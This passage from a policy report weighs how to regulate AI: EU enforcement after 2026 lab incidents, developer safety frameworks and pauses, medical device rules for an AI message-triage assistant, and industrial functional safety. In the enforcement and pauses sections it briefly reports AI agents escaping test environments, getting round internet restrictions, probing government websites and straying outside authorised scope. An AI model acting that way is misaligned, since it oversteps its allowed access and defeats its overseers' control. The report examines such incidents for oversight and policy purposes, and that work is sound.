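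Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The Commission also called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, the experts discussed losses of control, how well developers can monitor their models, and models that help improve themselves.

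The companies' replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission has so far announced no fine or finding of a breach.

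It may also lack the legal power to act on the incidents that prompted all this. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover an escape during testing. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official reads it differently, saying the rules do not apply during a test but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

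The Commission can point out that Article 55 requires providers to address risks from a model's "development", which would mean little if development were always exempt. The companies can answer that a model not yet on the market has no provider in the legal sense. The case for exemption looks weakest where a company was testing a model it already sold. If the Commission loses the argument, the EU's main law on frontier models will have a gap at the stage where the best-known failures of 2026 took place.

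Staffing is another weakness. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Forty people can ask a few companies good questions, but checking the answers against the companies' own records and models takes much more work.

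### Thresholds and restricted release

Developers wrote rules of this kind for themselves before the EU did. A typical safety framework lists the capabilities that could cause great harm, describes how the company will test for them, and requires stronger safeguards at each higher level of capability. Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reached the "High" level needed adequate safeguards before release. One that reached "Critical" also needed them during development, because a model that powerful could do damage before it was released. For hacking, "Critical" meant roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

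GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities, and OpenAI plans to admit more users and relax the restrictions for them over time.

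For a hospital, this may be the most useful idea in the case, because it separates the dangerous capability from the rest of the model. A message assistant built on Astra works just as well if the model refuses to write attack code. If the testers include companies that maintain widely used software, those companies can look for flaws before criminals have a comparable tool. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic similarly offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

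One drawback of this arrangement is that the public version may refuse to help a hospital's own security staff probe their network for weaknesses, because it cannot distinguish them from attackers. The arrangement also works only if the refusals hold against people who try hard to get round them, and if the company guards both the list of testers and the model's files. Restricted release does not help if an agent escapes during testing, before the developer has released anything.

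Virkkunen takes a stricter view. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, published by cash.ch, reports her saying that companies' warnings about their own products could be part of their marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. OpenAI could answer that it has not put the dangerous part on the general market. Whether that is good enough depends on how well it keeps that part separate, and at present OpenAI, which sells the model, has most of the evidence.

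Anthropic's framework once went further than restricted release, with a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. A new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company now relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. These may well give outsiders more information than the old policy did, but risk reports commit the company to much less than a pledge to pause.

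### The call to slow down

After the summer's incidents, some employees of AI companies argued in a letter that better safeguards for each model would not be enough if the models kept improving faster than the safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He called for outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed the call.

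Pacing in this sense means a slower schedule, not an indefinite halt. A company in a race does not have time for the safety work of examining what went wrong in a test, repairing the environment and repeating the test before starting the next training run. A slower schedule would give every developer that time, provided they all slowed down.

OpenAI, which asked in September for mandatory national safety rules, has also proposed making developers produce safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers use them for nuclear plants and railways. For a frontier training run, the main claim might be that no agent can cause serious harm outside the company while the run lasts. To support it, the developer would argue that the agents have no route to the internet, that somebody would notice if they found one, and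 that staff could then stop the run in time. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge them one by one.

Anthropic's breaches show both why a safety case would help and how it could fail. If the safety case had relied on the claim that "the test has no internet access", somebody would have had to check, and might have found the configuration error at Irregular. But if they had checked only by asking the contractor, the false claim would have remained. The value of a safety case depends largely on who tries to find flaws in it, which is a question for the debate on outside audits.

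Companies have already stopped some work without a legal duty to do so:

- **OpenAI, August:** it announced that it had suspended for two weeks the part of its training that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.
- **Anthropic, August:** it halted hacking tests by outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
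- **OpenAI, September:** after an agent got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, the company stopped the training run concerned. It then paused all other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.
- **OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra:** it shelved the release planned for October because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

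The companies gave something up when they made these decisions, which suggest that a developer can pause without collapsing. But most of the decisions came after something had gone wrong, and the companies themselves decided when to start again.

### Clinical errors and competition

A sceptical hospital manager could accept all of this and still ask how it helps the patient with the swollen calf, since capability thresholds don't cover an assistant misjudging a patient's message. The opinion piece in The Progressive cites a 2026 study in which a language model rated 52% of medical emergencies as less urgent than they were. The study did not involve this assistant or this hospital, but its result would worry anyone about to buy such an assistant, and systemic-risk rules would not have caught the errors.

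People who want to secure the models first can concede the point, because thresholds are meant for a different kind of harm. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by Chinese and British researchers, recommends prompt containment for frequent harms that spread quickly. For harm that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. According to the report, the conditions that could trigger the worst outcomes are still poorly understood, so nobody can be sure that today's thresholds are in the right places.

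There is also some overlap. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it strayed outside its authorised scope, and staying within scope is what a factory most needs from an agent that can slow down a pump. So the objection shows that a secure model is not enough to make a hospital product safe, but it does not refute the claim that hospitals also need secure models, since no amount of local testing would have protected Medicare's portal.

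Competition is a harder problem. A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff to one that does not, and it may lose influence over how the industry behaves. Anthropic was among the companies most willing to bind themselves, but it gave up its pledge to pause when it might have to do so without a clear lead. Virkkunen said there was a clear danger that tough global competition would lead companies to release products they had not tested enough.

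The pauses of August and September are little evidence of whether a company would give up a year's lead because of a danger that had not yet made the news. Defenders of voluntary limits can cite the pauses because they happened in the middle of that competition, but they followed embarrassing incidents, and most were short or covered only part of the companies' work. The White House Accord of September 2026, which six American technology companies signed, has no legal force.

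Most people who take competition seriously therefore argue for law, which binds all rivals at once. This is why Amodei wants governments to cooperate and OpenAI has asked for mandatory rules, although large companies can also bear the cost of such rules more easily than small ones. There is still no working example of this approach. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Without such reports, a regulator would struggle to know whether anyone was keeping to a limit. Bloomberg expects formal EU proceedings to increase tension with the Trump administration, which accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. The EU's strongest sanction is to keep a model off the European market, but the developer could go on training it in the United States or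 China, and an agent that escaped there could still reach a hospital in Europe.

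## The case for regulating each medical use

Medical device regulators judge a product by how it works for particular patients when particular staff use it. They consider which model it runs on, but a good model is only part of a safe product. A model that outscores most doctors in a medical exam may still miss a possible sign of a blood clot, such as a swollen calf mentioned in a patient's message about physiotherapy. It may also perform worse for patients who write in a second language.

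Glenn Cohen, a professor of health law at Harvard, contrasted medical AI with aspirin in an interview for Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* People respond differently to aspirin, he said, but doctors can largely describe those differences in advance. With medical AI, the results also depend on a hospital's resources, staffing and training, and on the age and experience of the people using it. The same message assistant might be safe in one hospital and dangerous in another.

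The European Academies' Science Advisory Council (EASAC) and the Federation of European Academies of Medicine want policymakers to treat AI like any other measure in healthcare. In EASAC's *AI in European Healthcare*, published on 30 September 2026, their working group of 22 scientists asks for proof of benefit, an understanding of the risks and continuous monitoring. Luis Martí-Bonmatí, who co-chaired the group, wants clear specifications for showing clinical benefit in different populations and settings. These demands go further than the rules for frontier models, which do not require anyone to show that a hospital is better off with the model.

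The benefit also has to matter to patients. Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), tests AI products in a sandbox called the AI Airlock. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) reports that one lesson from the Airlock is that a statistically significant result may have no clinical importance. Suppose a new version of the assistant agrees with experienced nurses on 94% of messages, up from 93%. With enough messages, that improvement would be statistically significant, but if it all came from requests to move appointments, no patient with a blood clot would see a doctor sooner.

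A declared purpose also makes testing manageable. Gilbert, Harvey and colleagues argued in *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023) that chatbots are very hard to validate because they can receive and produce an almost unlimited range of text. But a firm that sells an assistant for ranking messages from adults recovering from surgery can collect a few thousand such messages, find out what happened to the patients, and see how the assistant would have ranked the messages.

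### The assistant under American law

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took several kinds of software out of that definition. One is administrative software, such as a program that books appointments. Another is decision support that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as heart monitors.
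2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The hospital assistant meets the first condition as long as it works only from text. If the firm let patients attach a photograph of the leg and had the model analyse it, the assistant would lose the exemption. The assistant also meets the second condition.

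The third condition is less clear, because an urgency level is a single answer. From 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) read this condition narrowly and expected exempt software to offer options, leaving the choice to the professional. In January 2026 it relaxed this position, and it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Makers of decision-support software had wanted this for years. But the revision is guidance, which the FDA can change far more easily than Congress can change the law, so a firm that builds a business on it depends on the FDA continuing not to enforce the rules.

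The assistant probably fails the fourth condition. The nurse can't check the ranking of a message she hasn't opened, and the product is meant to decide which messages she opens first. The software firm could reply that she has the patient's own words in front of her and can check the ranking in seconds, but that is true only of the messages at the top of the queue. The FDA also holds that a professional facing an urgent decision has no time for an independent review. The hospital is buying the assistant because its nurse is short of time, so it is hard to argue that she has enough time to check it.

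As a device, the assistant would need to go through one of three routes, unless the FDA placed it among the low-risk products that need no review before sale:

- **510(k) clearance.** The firm shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Most AI devices have come this way.
- **De Novo classification.** This is for a new kind of product with low or moderate risk and no suitable predecessor. If the FDA agrees, later products can use it as their point of comparison.
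- **Premarket approval.** The firm must prove safety and effectiveness with its own evidence, usually from clinical trials. The FDA keeps this for the highest risks.

In 2018 Viz.ai used the De Novo route for software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke and alerts a specialist. Other makers of triage software for scans could then seek 510(k) clearance by comparison with it. A program that ranks written messages is a different kind of product, so the first company to make one would probably have to go through De Novo and do work that would later benefit its competitors.

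### The same assistant in the EU

The EU sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Makers of most class I devices can declare for themselves that their products meet the law. For devices in class IIa and above, a notified body must check this before sale. Notified bodies are independent organisations that national authorities appoint to carry out these checks, known as conformity assessments.

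Under the EU's classification rule for software, a program that provides information used to decide on diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa. It moves to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or make surgery necessary, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A clot in the calf can travel to the lungs and kill, so on a strict reading the message assistant belongs in class III, the same class as a heart valve. The firm would argue for IIa on the grounds that its product only changes the order in which a nurse reads messages. In any of these classes, it would have to convince a notified body.

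Under the AI Act, an AI system that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. So a class IIa assistant is high-risk, and a self-declared class I assistant generally isn't. The Act also lists certain sensitive uses separately, including emergency triage of patients. It is debatable whether a hospital's evening message queue is emergency triage.

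Once the high-risk duties apply, the software firm must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable and representative data, and keep technical documentation. It must also build in automatic logging and effective human oversight, and show that the product is accurate and secure. The hospital must follow the instructions for use, monitor how the assistant works, and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. Device law already requires much of this, particularly risk management and clinical evidence. The AI Act is more specific about data, logs and oversight.

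The European Commission describes the two laws together as a clear framework, but device makers find it less clear. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), MedTech Europe told the Commission that its draft guidelines on high-risk systems left companies uncertain about devices that combine AI with fixed rules. The assistant might well be such a device, since it could use a fixed rule to send every message containing "chest pain" to the top and use the model for the rest. MedTech Europe wants to know whether the whole system would then count as AI or only the part with the model.

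The software firm can change most of these results by changing what it sells the product for, even if it leaves the code alone.

| Declared purpose | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts messages into appointments, prescriptions and bills | Not a device; administrative software | Probably not a device |
| Summarises each message for a nurse who also reads the original | Probably not a device if the summary adds no advice | Borderline; more likely a device if it picks out clinical signs |
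| Ranks messages by clinical urgency | Very probably a device, because the nurse cannot check the ranking in time | Device in class IIa or above; notified body; high-risk AI duties |
| Tells patients whether they need to go to hospital | Outside the exemption, which covers only support for professionals; the FDA leaves some simple symptom checklists alone | Device in class IIa or above; notified body; high-risk AI duties |

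### Where a medical purpose begins

A firm can't avoid device law just by choosing a modest label, because regulators also read its instructions and advertising. A sales brochure promising that the inbox tool "never misses an emergency" would override the label. But many possible uses fall between an inbox tool and a diagnosis.

In February 2026, the MHRA brought together regulators, clinicians, companies and patient representatives to examine where regulatory boundaries lie, using two real products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the participants' views, not MHRA policy. The first product, TORTUS, listens to consultations and writes the clinical notes. Its maker has declared it a class I device and wanted to know when a note-taking program starts to support diagnosis. The second is Nu, a health coach that the digital healthcare company Numan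 offers as a wellness tool, outside medical device law. Numan was planning to have Nu explain customers' blood test results.

The participants thought Nu would approach the boundary once it used a person's own medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. They found ordinary advice harder to classify. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is normally a lifestyle tip, but they felt it could be medical advice for someone taking medication for obesity. They also couldn't tell from the existing rules whether telling a user that she is anaemic would count as a "direct diagnosis" when telling her that her iron is low might not. The answer affects the product's class under British law and therefore the evidence its maker must produce.

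The participants put some weight on wording. In their view, "You have this disease" would point towards a medical device, while "You may have this disease" leaves the decision to the user. This is a poor test for software built on a language model, because one line in the standing instructions will make the model say "may" every time, and a frightened patient may not notice the difference. The participants seem to have seen this problem. They thought that the maker's stated intention and a disclaimer were not enough, and that what the product does and the risk it poses should decide whether it is a medical device.

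This decision matters because a product that falls outside device law also escapes the duty of post-market monitoring, which means collecting and acting on evidence of its performance and harms in use. If the assistant counts only as an inbox tool, that law does not require the software firm to find out whether patients with blood clots are waiting until morning. The unmonitored group may become large because it includes some note-taking software, which can harm patients whatever its legal status, for instance by leaving an allergy out of a summary. The MHRA has confirmed that some products that only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not devices, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. About 40% of British GPs reportedly use AI note-takers, according to Eastern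 Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*.

### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, came into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported. Duties for uses the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. If the message assistant belongs to both groups, its maker will have to consider both dates.

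Supporters of the delay had a practical case. The European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for meeting the duties, and several countries had been slow to appoint supervisory authorities. Without standards, the software firm and its notified body would both have had to guess what counts as adequate logging or representative data. Big companies can pay lawyers to help with this, but a firm with fifteen employees might keep its product off the European market.

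Opponents, including digital-rights groups, replied that hospitals were buying AI in the meantime, and that the delay rewarded firms that had done nothing to prepare. The Act's transitional rules add to their worry. A high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate final deadline. Firms therefore have a reason to launch before August 2028, and some years later hospitals could still be using an assistant that never had to meet the new requirements.

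The loss is smaller than it sounds for a class IIa assistant, because device law still requires a notified body to examine it. The delay matters more for products that the AI Act covers but device law does not.

A pending revision of device law could make a bigger difference than the delay. The December 2025 proposal would stop applying the AI Act's high-risk duties directly to medical devices and leave the Commission to write AI requirements into device law later. Until it did, a notified body would have no AI-specific requirements on logs or human oversight to check the assistant against. The proposal would also put some software into lower device classes, which could remove the notified body from some products. EASAC's scientists and industry both support integrating the AI Act with device law, but they may mean different things by it. The scientists want AI-specific requirements that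 work in healthcare, while a firm could be content with a single set of paperwork in which those requirements have been reduced.

### Chatbots that declare no medical purpose

The patient with the swollen calf may ask a general chatbot instead of writing to the hospital. It could tell her that the swelling is normal after a knee replacement, or that she should go to hospital that night. A firm that sold a program for giving that answer would need to satisfy a device regulator. The chatbot can give the same answer without being regulated as a device, because its developer sells it for general use, including writing, coding and cooking, and adds a line saying that it is no substitute for a doctor.

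In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter gave two popular models the FDA's criteria for exempt decision support and asked them to stay within those limits. The models still readily gave the kind of advice that would make software a medical device, including in emergencies. If a developer's instructions can't keep a model within the exemption, a disclaimer aimed at the user is even less likely to.

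**The United States.** When deciding a product's intended use, the FDA may consider its design and the circumstances of its sale as well as what the developer says. But under the agency's own rule, it cannot infer a medical purpose solely from the developer's knowledge that people use the product that way. The agency has also shown little interest in regulating such products. In January 2026 Marty Makary, as FDA commissioner, said it would not go after software such as ChatGPT for simply providing information. It has been more cautious about chatbots that offer therapy. It asked its outside advisers about them in November 2025, when it had not yet authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

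OpenAI tested the boundary the same month that Makary spoke by launching ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and ask for help understanding test results. OpenAI said the service was not for diagnosis or treatment, and at first did not offer it in the EU or the UK. The British workshop thought that the same feature, explaining a person's own blood tests, might make Nu a medical device.

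British law has the same gap. The workshop's participants strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, for commercial as well as medical reasons. A company that makes its health coach refuse questions outside its tested purpose has a safer product, but it loses business when frustrated customers take those questions to a general chatbot that will answer them.

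A ban on medical advice would be hard to defend, though, without knowing what people would do instead. Some would call a doctor, while others would search the web or wait. Advocates of faster adoption ask for AI in hospitals to be compared with the care that patients would otherwise get, and that comparison applies at least as strongly to someone at home at two in the morning. The rule would also be hard to write. A model that will explain how blood clots form, but not whether a user might have one in their calf, has to make the distinction that a room full of experts struggled to make.

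**Australia.** The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) also regulates software by its purpose, so a general chatbot is outside its rules if the developer makes no medical claims. It has been clearer about note-taking software. A product that proposes a diagnosis or treatment the clinician did not mention is a medical device and, unless exempt, needs an entry in the national register. Australia's exemption for decision support resembles the American one, but it usefully still requires makers of exempt products to meet basic safety principles, notify the TGA and report harm. In the US, software that meets the four conditions is not a device, so no device duties apply.

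Some products based on large language models are regulated as medical devices. In Europe, the German product Prof. Valmed, which answers doctors' questions from a library of vetted medical sources, obtained class IIb certification in 2025. TORTUS is on the British market as a device, but on its maker's own declaration. In the US, Weissman and colleagues found in early 2025 that the FDA had not authorised any large language model as decision support, although it had authorised around a thousand devices that use other kinds of AI, most of them for medical images. A product with a narrow purpose and controlled sources can therefore be certified. It is much harder to see how a general-purpose chatbot could be, and its developer has no reason to apply.

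### What Britain plans to change

The UK has the most developed plan for closing these gaps. On 10 September 2026 an independent commission set up by the MHRA published 44 recommendations in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). Its chairs, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, wrote that people had argued only about how healthcare should use AI, not whether it should. HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the commission's research did not think the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance. Two-thirds of the industry respondents thought it restricted innovation, according to techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*. Both complaints can be right, because a rule written for hip replacements may delay a harmless update and let a dangerous one through.

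The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026), but no law changed that day. The MHRA has promised a detailed plan by spring 2027, and until then much of what is described below remains an intention.

The MHRA will explore a "master file" for general-purpose AI models, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). Regulators already use master files for other products. A supplier gives the regulator confidential information about a component, and any manufacturer that uses the component can refer to the file without seeing its contents. The developer of a frontier model could describe its training, tests and known weaknesses once, and the maker of the message assistant could refer to that file when applying for authorisation.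 The commission had been discussing the idea since January, according to its *Summary Minutes Fourth Meeting of the National Commission* (2026).

This would give the regulator evidence that the software firm cannot supply itself. But the scheme would be opt-in, and a developer that earns little from British hospitals may not want to hand over its test results. The commission's plan has no obvious way to compel it. The MHRA also intends to issue guidance on how device makers should document where a model comes from, what their product depends on and what risks follow. A firm whose supplier does not share this information will be unable to complete parts of that documentation.

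**Shared responsibility.** The commission wants manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators to have distinct duties. Contracts between a manufacturer and a hospital should state which risk controls each side will provide. This responds to a concern, quoted by HTN, that frontline staff might be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". For the message assistant, the software firm might promise to warn the hospital before it changes the instructions that define an urgent message. The hospital might promise that somebody will read every message by nine in the evening, however low the assistant ranks it, which could protect the patient with the swollen calf better than anything in the model.

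Health departments would also write guidance to help hospitals judge whether they are ready for AI, and would work together to give patients a route to redress if their care falls below a reasonable standard. A working group is to make sure everyone understands who is responsible for what. Its members include the care regulator and the body that handles negligence claims against the health service in England.

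The commission found that many AI products reach patients as self-declared class I devices, so regulators have a limited understanding of their risks and benefits. It thinks some of these products need more than self-registration. It also wants staged authorisation, in which a new product would start under close supervision, in hospitals that can show they are ready for it, while the maker gathers evidence for full authorisation. Afterwards, the MHRA would monitor products continuously. Eastern Eye reports that the MHRA could withdraw a product that stopped working well and penalise a developer whose product fell short, and that patients could gain a right to know when AI is involved in their care.

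The MHRA will also consult by spring 2027 on how to decide what a product is for, and will consider its functions, design and setting as well as its maker's description. This could be the most important change, because if the regulator can look at what a program does, its maker won't be able to avoid regulation for long by calling it an inbox tool. The same reasoning could extend regulation to general chatbots. The MHRA has promised separate guidance on AI devices sold directly to consumers, but it hasn't said that it will treat a general chatbot as a device.

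The consultation could also remove some products from regulation, because it will cover exemptions for some software. techUK, which represents technology companies, complained of "over-classification" in its evidence to the commission. The industry likes the commission's idea of regulating each function of a product separately. The message assistant's ranking would then face a full assessment, and its summaries a lighter one or none. This would save work, but the nurse uses both functions together. If she stops reading the original messages because the summaries are good, the summaries become part of the decision.

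### Is product-by-product review too slow and too expensive?

Cohen favours regulation but takes the objection seriously. He told the Harvard Gazette that no federal regulator ever reviews the vast majority of medical AI in the US, and that putting all of it through the FDA's process for drugs, or even the one for devices, would often be prohibitively slow and expensive. The FDA also doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, so if an assistant's safety depends on how many nurses are on duty, it is hard to say where the agency's job ends.

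Vetting AI is still expensive if it is left to hospitals. People in large hospital systems have told Cohen that properly vetting a complex new algorithm and its introduction costs $300,000 to $500,000. If 200 hospitals each did this for the same assistant, they would spend $60 million to $100 million in total, much of it to learn the same things. Small hospitals would not spend this money. The Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, have recommended that hospitals test and monitor AI continuously, but Cohen thinks many could not afford to do so properly. They would then have to do without AI or use it unchecked, and he points out that AI may be most helpful to hospitals with few specialists.

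This is a good argument for doing part of the work once, centrally. A regulator or notified body can check the assistant's general performance, so that the hospital can concentrate on its own patients and staff. Scale is another reason, because a low error rate can still put many patients at risk once a product is widely used, as the MHRA's workshop noted. Suppose the assistant seriously misranks one message in a thousand. A single hospital with 300 messages a day would see such an error about every three days and might attribute each one to bad luck, but 200 such hospitals would see 60 a day between them.

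Regulators do not claim that the present system is fast enough. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in June that his agency's methods rely on a long development time, which AI does not have. To address this, regulators want lighter oversight where evidence shows the risk is low, early written advice on a product's class and route to market, and less evidence before launch in exchange for more afterwards. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* notes that the commission also wants makers to be able to agree future changes with the regulator in advance, as the FDA already allows.

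A bill before the British Parliament would go further and create the power to set up a system in which the MHRA could assess and license devices itself, without an outside body. Arnold & Porter report an official estimate that another part of the bill, on sharing information with regulators abroad, could bring some products to market three to six months sooner. That would help a small firm with little cash, but bringing a device to market would still take far longer than changing a general chatbot, which can be done overnight.

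Staged authorisation also has a weakness that the regulators have yet to address. The first hospitals to get a new product would be those that can show they are able to supervise it, mostly large and well-staffed ones. Smaller hospitals would wait for the results, but by the regulators' own reasoning about settings, success in a big teaching hospital is limited evidence for a district hospital with one nurse on the evening shift. The commission could reduce the problem by including some ordinary hospitals among the early sites.

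### Why most countries start with the use

Regulating each medical use is the only option many governments have. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one of them, in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. These governments cannot license or tax the companies that build the most capable models, but they can regulate the hospital that uses one and the firm that sells it a product. Health, finance and consumer authorities were doing that kind of work long before language models existed, and four in five of the bodies in the study have mandates older than general-purpose AI.

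Much of what these governments have written about general-purpose AI has little legal force. Only 22% of the provisions in the survey are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. The duties that do apply fall mostly on those who deploy, buy or supply applications. The survey is a working paper, and it counts both old laws that apply to AI incidentally and new ones written for it.

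Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks governments in this position should accept their limits and concentrate on how people use the models. He thinks outside attempts to constrain frontier developers are politically fragile. Schwab and colleagues are less willing to give up on regulating the models themselves, because the dangerous capabilities arise there. They found that prohibitions are nearly four times as likely to address what someone does with a system as what the system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they studied legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

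## Safety rules for AI in factories, plants and infrastructure

Industrial safety engineers assume that a machine's ordinary controls will eventually fail, so they add a separate safeguard to prevent an accident when that happens. They start with a hazard analysis, in which they identify anything that could cause harm, such as high pressure in a pipe, and work out what might set it off, how often, and how badly it could hurt someone. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reproduces an international technical report on AI in safety systems, gives the usual order of defences. Engineers first try to remove the hazard by changing the design, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on instructions to users.

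Engineers might design out the hazard in the pump that the maintenance agent looks after by fitting a motor too weak to burst the pipe. If the process needs a stronger motor, they can add a pressure sensor and a small controller that cuts the power at ten bar, whatever the main control system is doing. A sign telling staff not to exceed ten bar is the weakest defence. The automatic cut-off is a safety function, which brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular dangerous event threatens. Functional safety is the part of a plant's overall safety that depends on such functions working correctly.

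The general standard for this work is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It has four safety integrity levels, and a safety function needs a higher level the more a plant relies on it to reduce a risk. For functions that work continuously, or that a plant needs more than once a year, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures, meaning those that leave the function unable to protect anyone.

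| Safety integrity level | Ceiling on dangerous failures | Failure-free test hours for 95% confidence | The same test on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | about 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | about 34,000 years |

### How much testing would be enough

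The test hours in the table follow from a short calculation. Suppose a safety function fails dangerously exactly once in a million hours on average, at a constant rate. The chance that it gets through a test of T hours without failing is

e^(−T/1,000,000),

which falls to about 5% when T reaches three million. If a function does get through three million hours, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than the ceiling for level 2. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the test has to last for three divided by the failure rate. A year has 8,760 hours, so one machine would need about 342 years. A single failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

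A manufacturer can shorten the wait by testing many machines at once. A thousand pressure switches would complete three million hours of testing in 125 days. This works for switches because they are built the same way and fail mainly through wear and chance defects, and because the manufacturer can test them in the conditions they will meet in use.

This kind of testing works much less well for a frontier model. The developer may replace the model every few months, and hours of testing on the old version are weak evidence about the new one. The software firm may also rewrite the model's instructions. Even if both stayed the same, a thousand copies of one model would not provide a thousand independent tests. A model fails because something in its input leads it to the wrong answer, not because it wears out like a switch, and other copies will tend to make the same mistake with the same input.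 If no pump in the test produces the log entry that the model misreads, 125 days of success will not reveal the problem. A plant that pumps solvents also can't rely much on a trial at plants that pump water. An attacker would look for inputs that nobody had tested.

Ordinary software also fails in this way, and engineers have never relied on test hours alone to show that it is safe. They write down what a program must do, review how it works and check each requirement. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes a robust body of knowledge on avoiding such design faults in conventional software, but notes that developers of machine learning work less from a specification and more from data. Nobody has written down what a frontier model should do with every possible maintenance log, so a reviewer has no complete list to check it against. If the model keeps learning in use, its behaviour also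 moves away from what the engineers tested.

### Keeping the model out of the safety function

The same technical report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I with existing safety standards. For class II, those standards cover only part of the job, but additional methods can cover the rest. For class III, no adequate methods were known when the report was published in 2024. The report expects deep-learning models to fall mostly into class II or III. A frontier model seems to belong in class III, because it accepts almost any text and the plant's engineers can see little of how it reaches an answer.

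For class III technology, the report supports using AI in a plant only if the AI is outside the safety function and separate enough that it cannot affect that function. Engineers can then apply the existing standards to the safety function without having to prove anything about the model.

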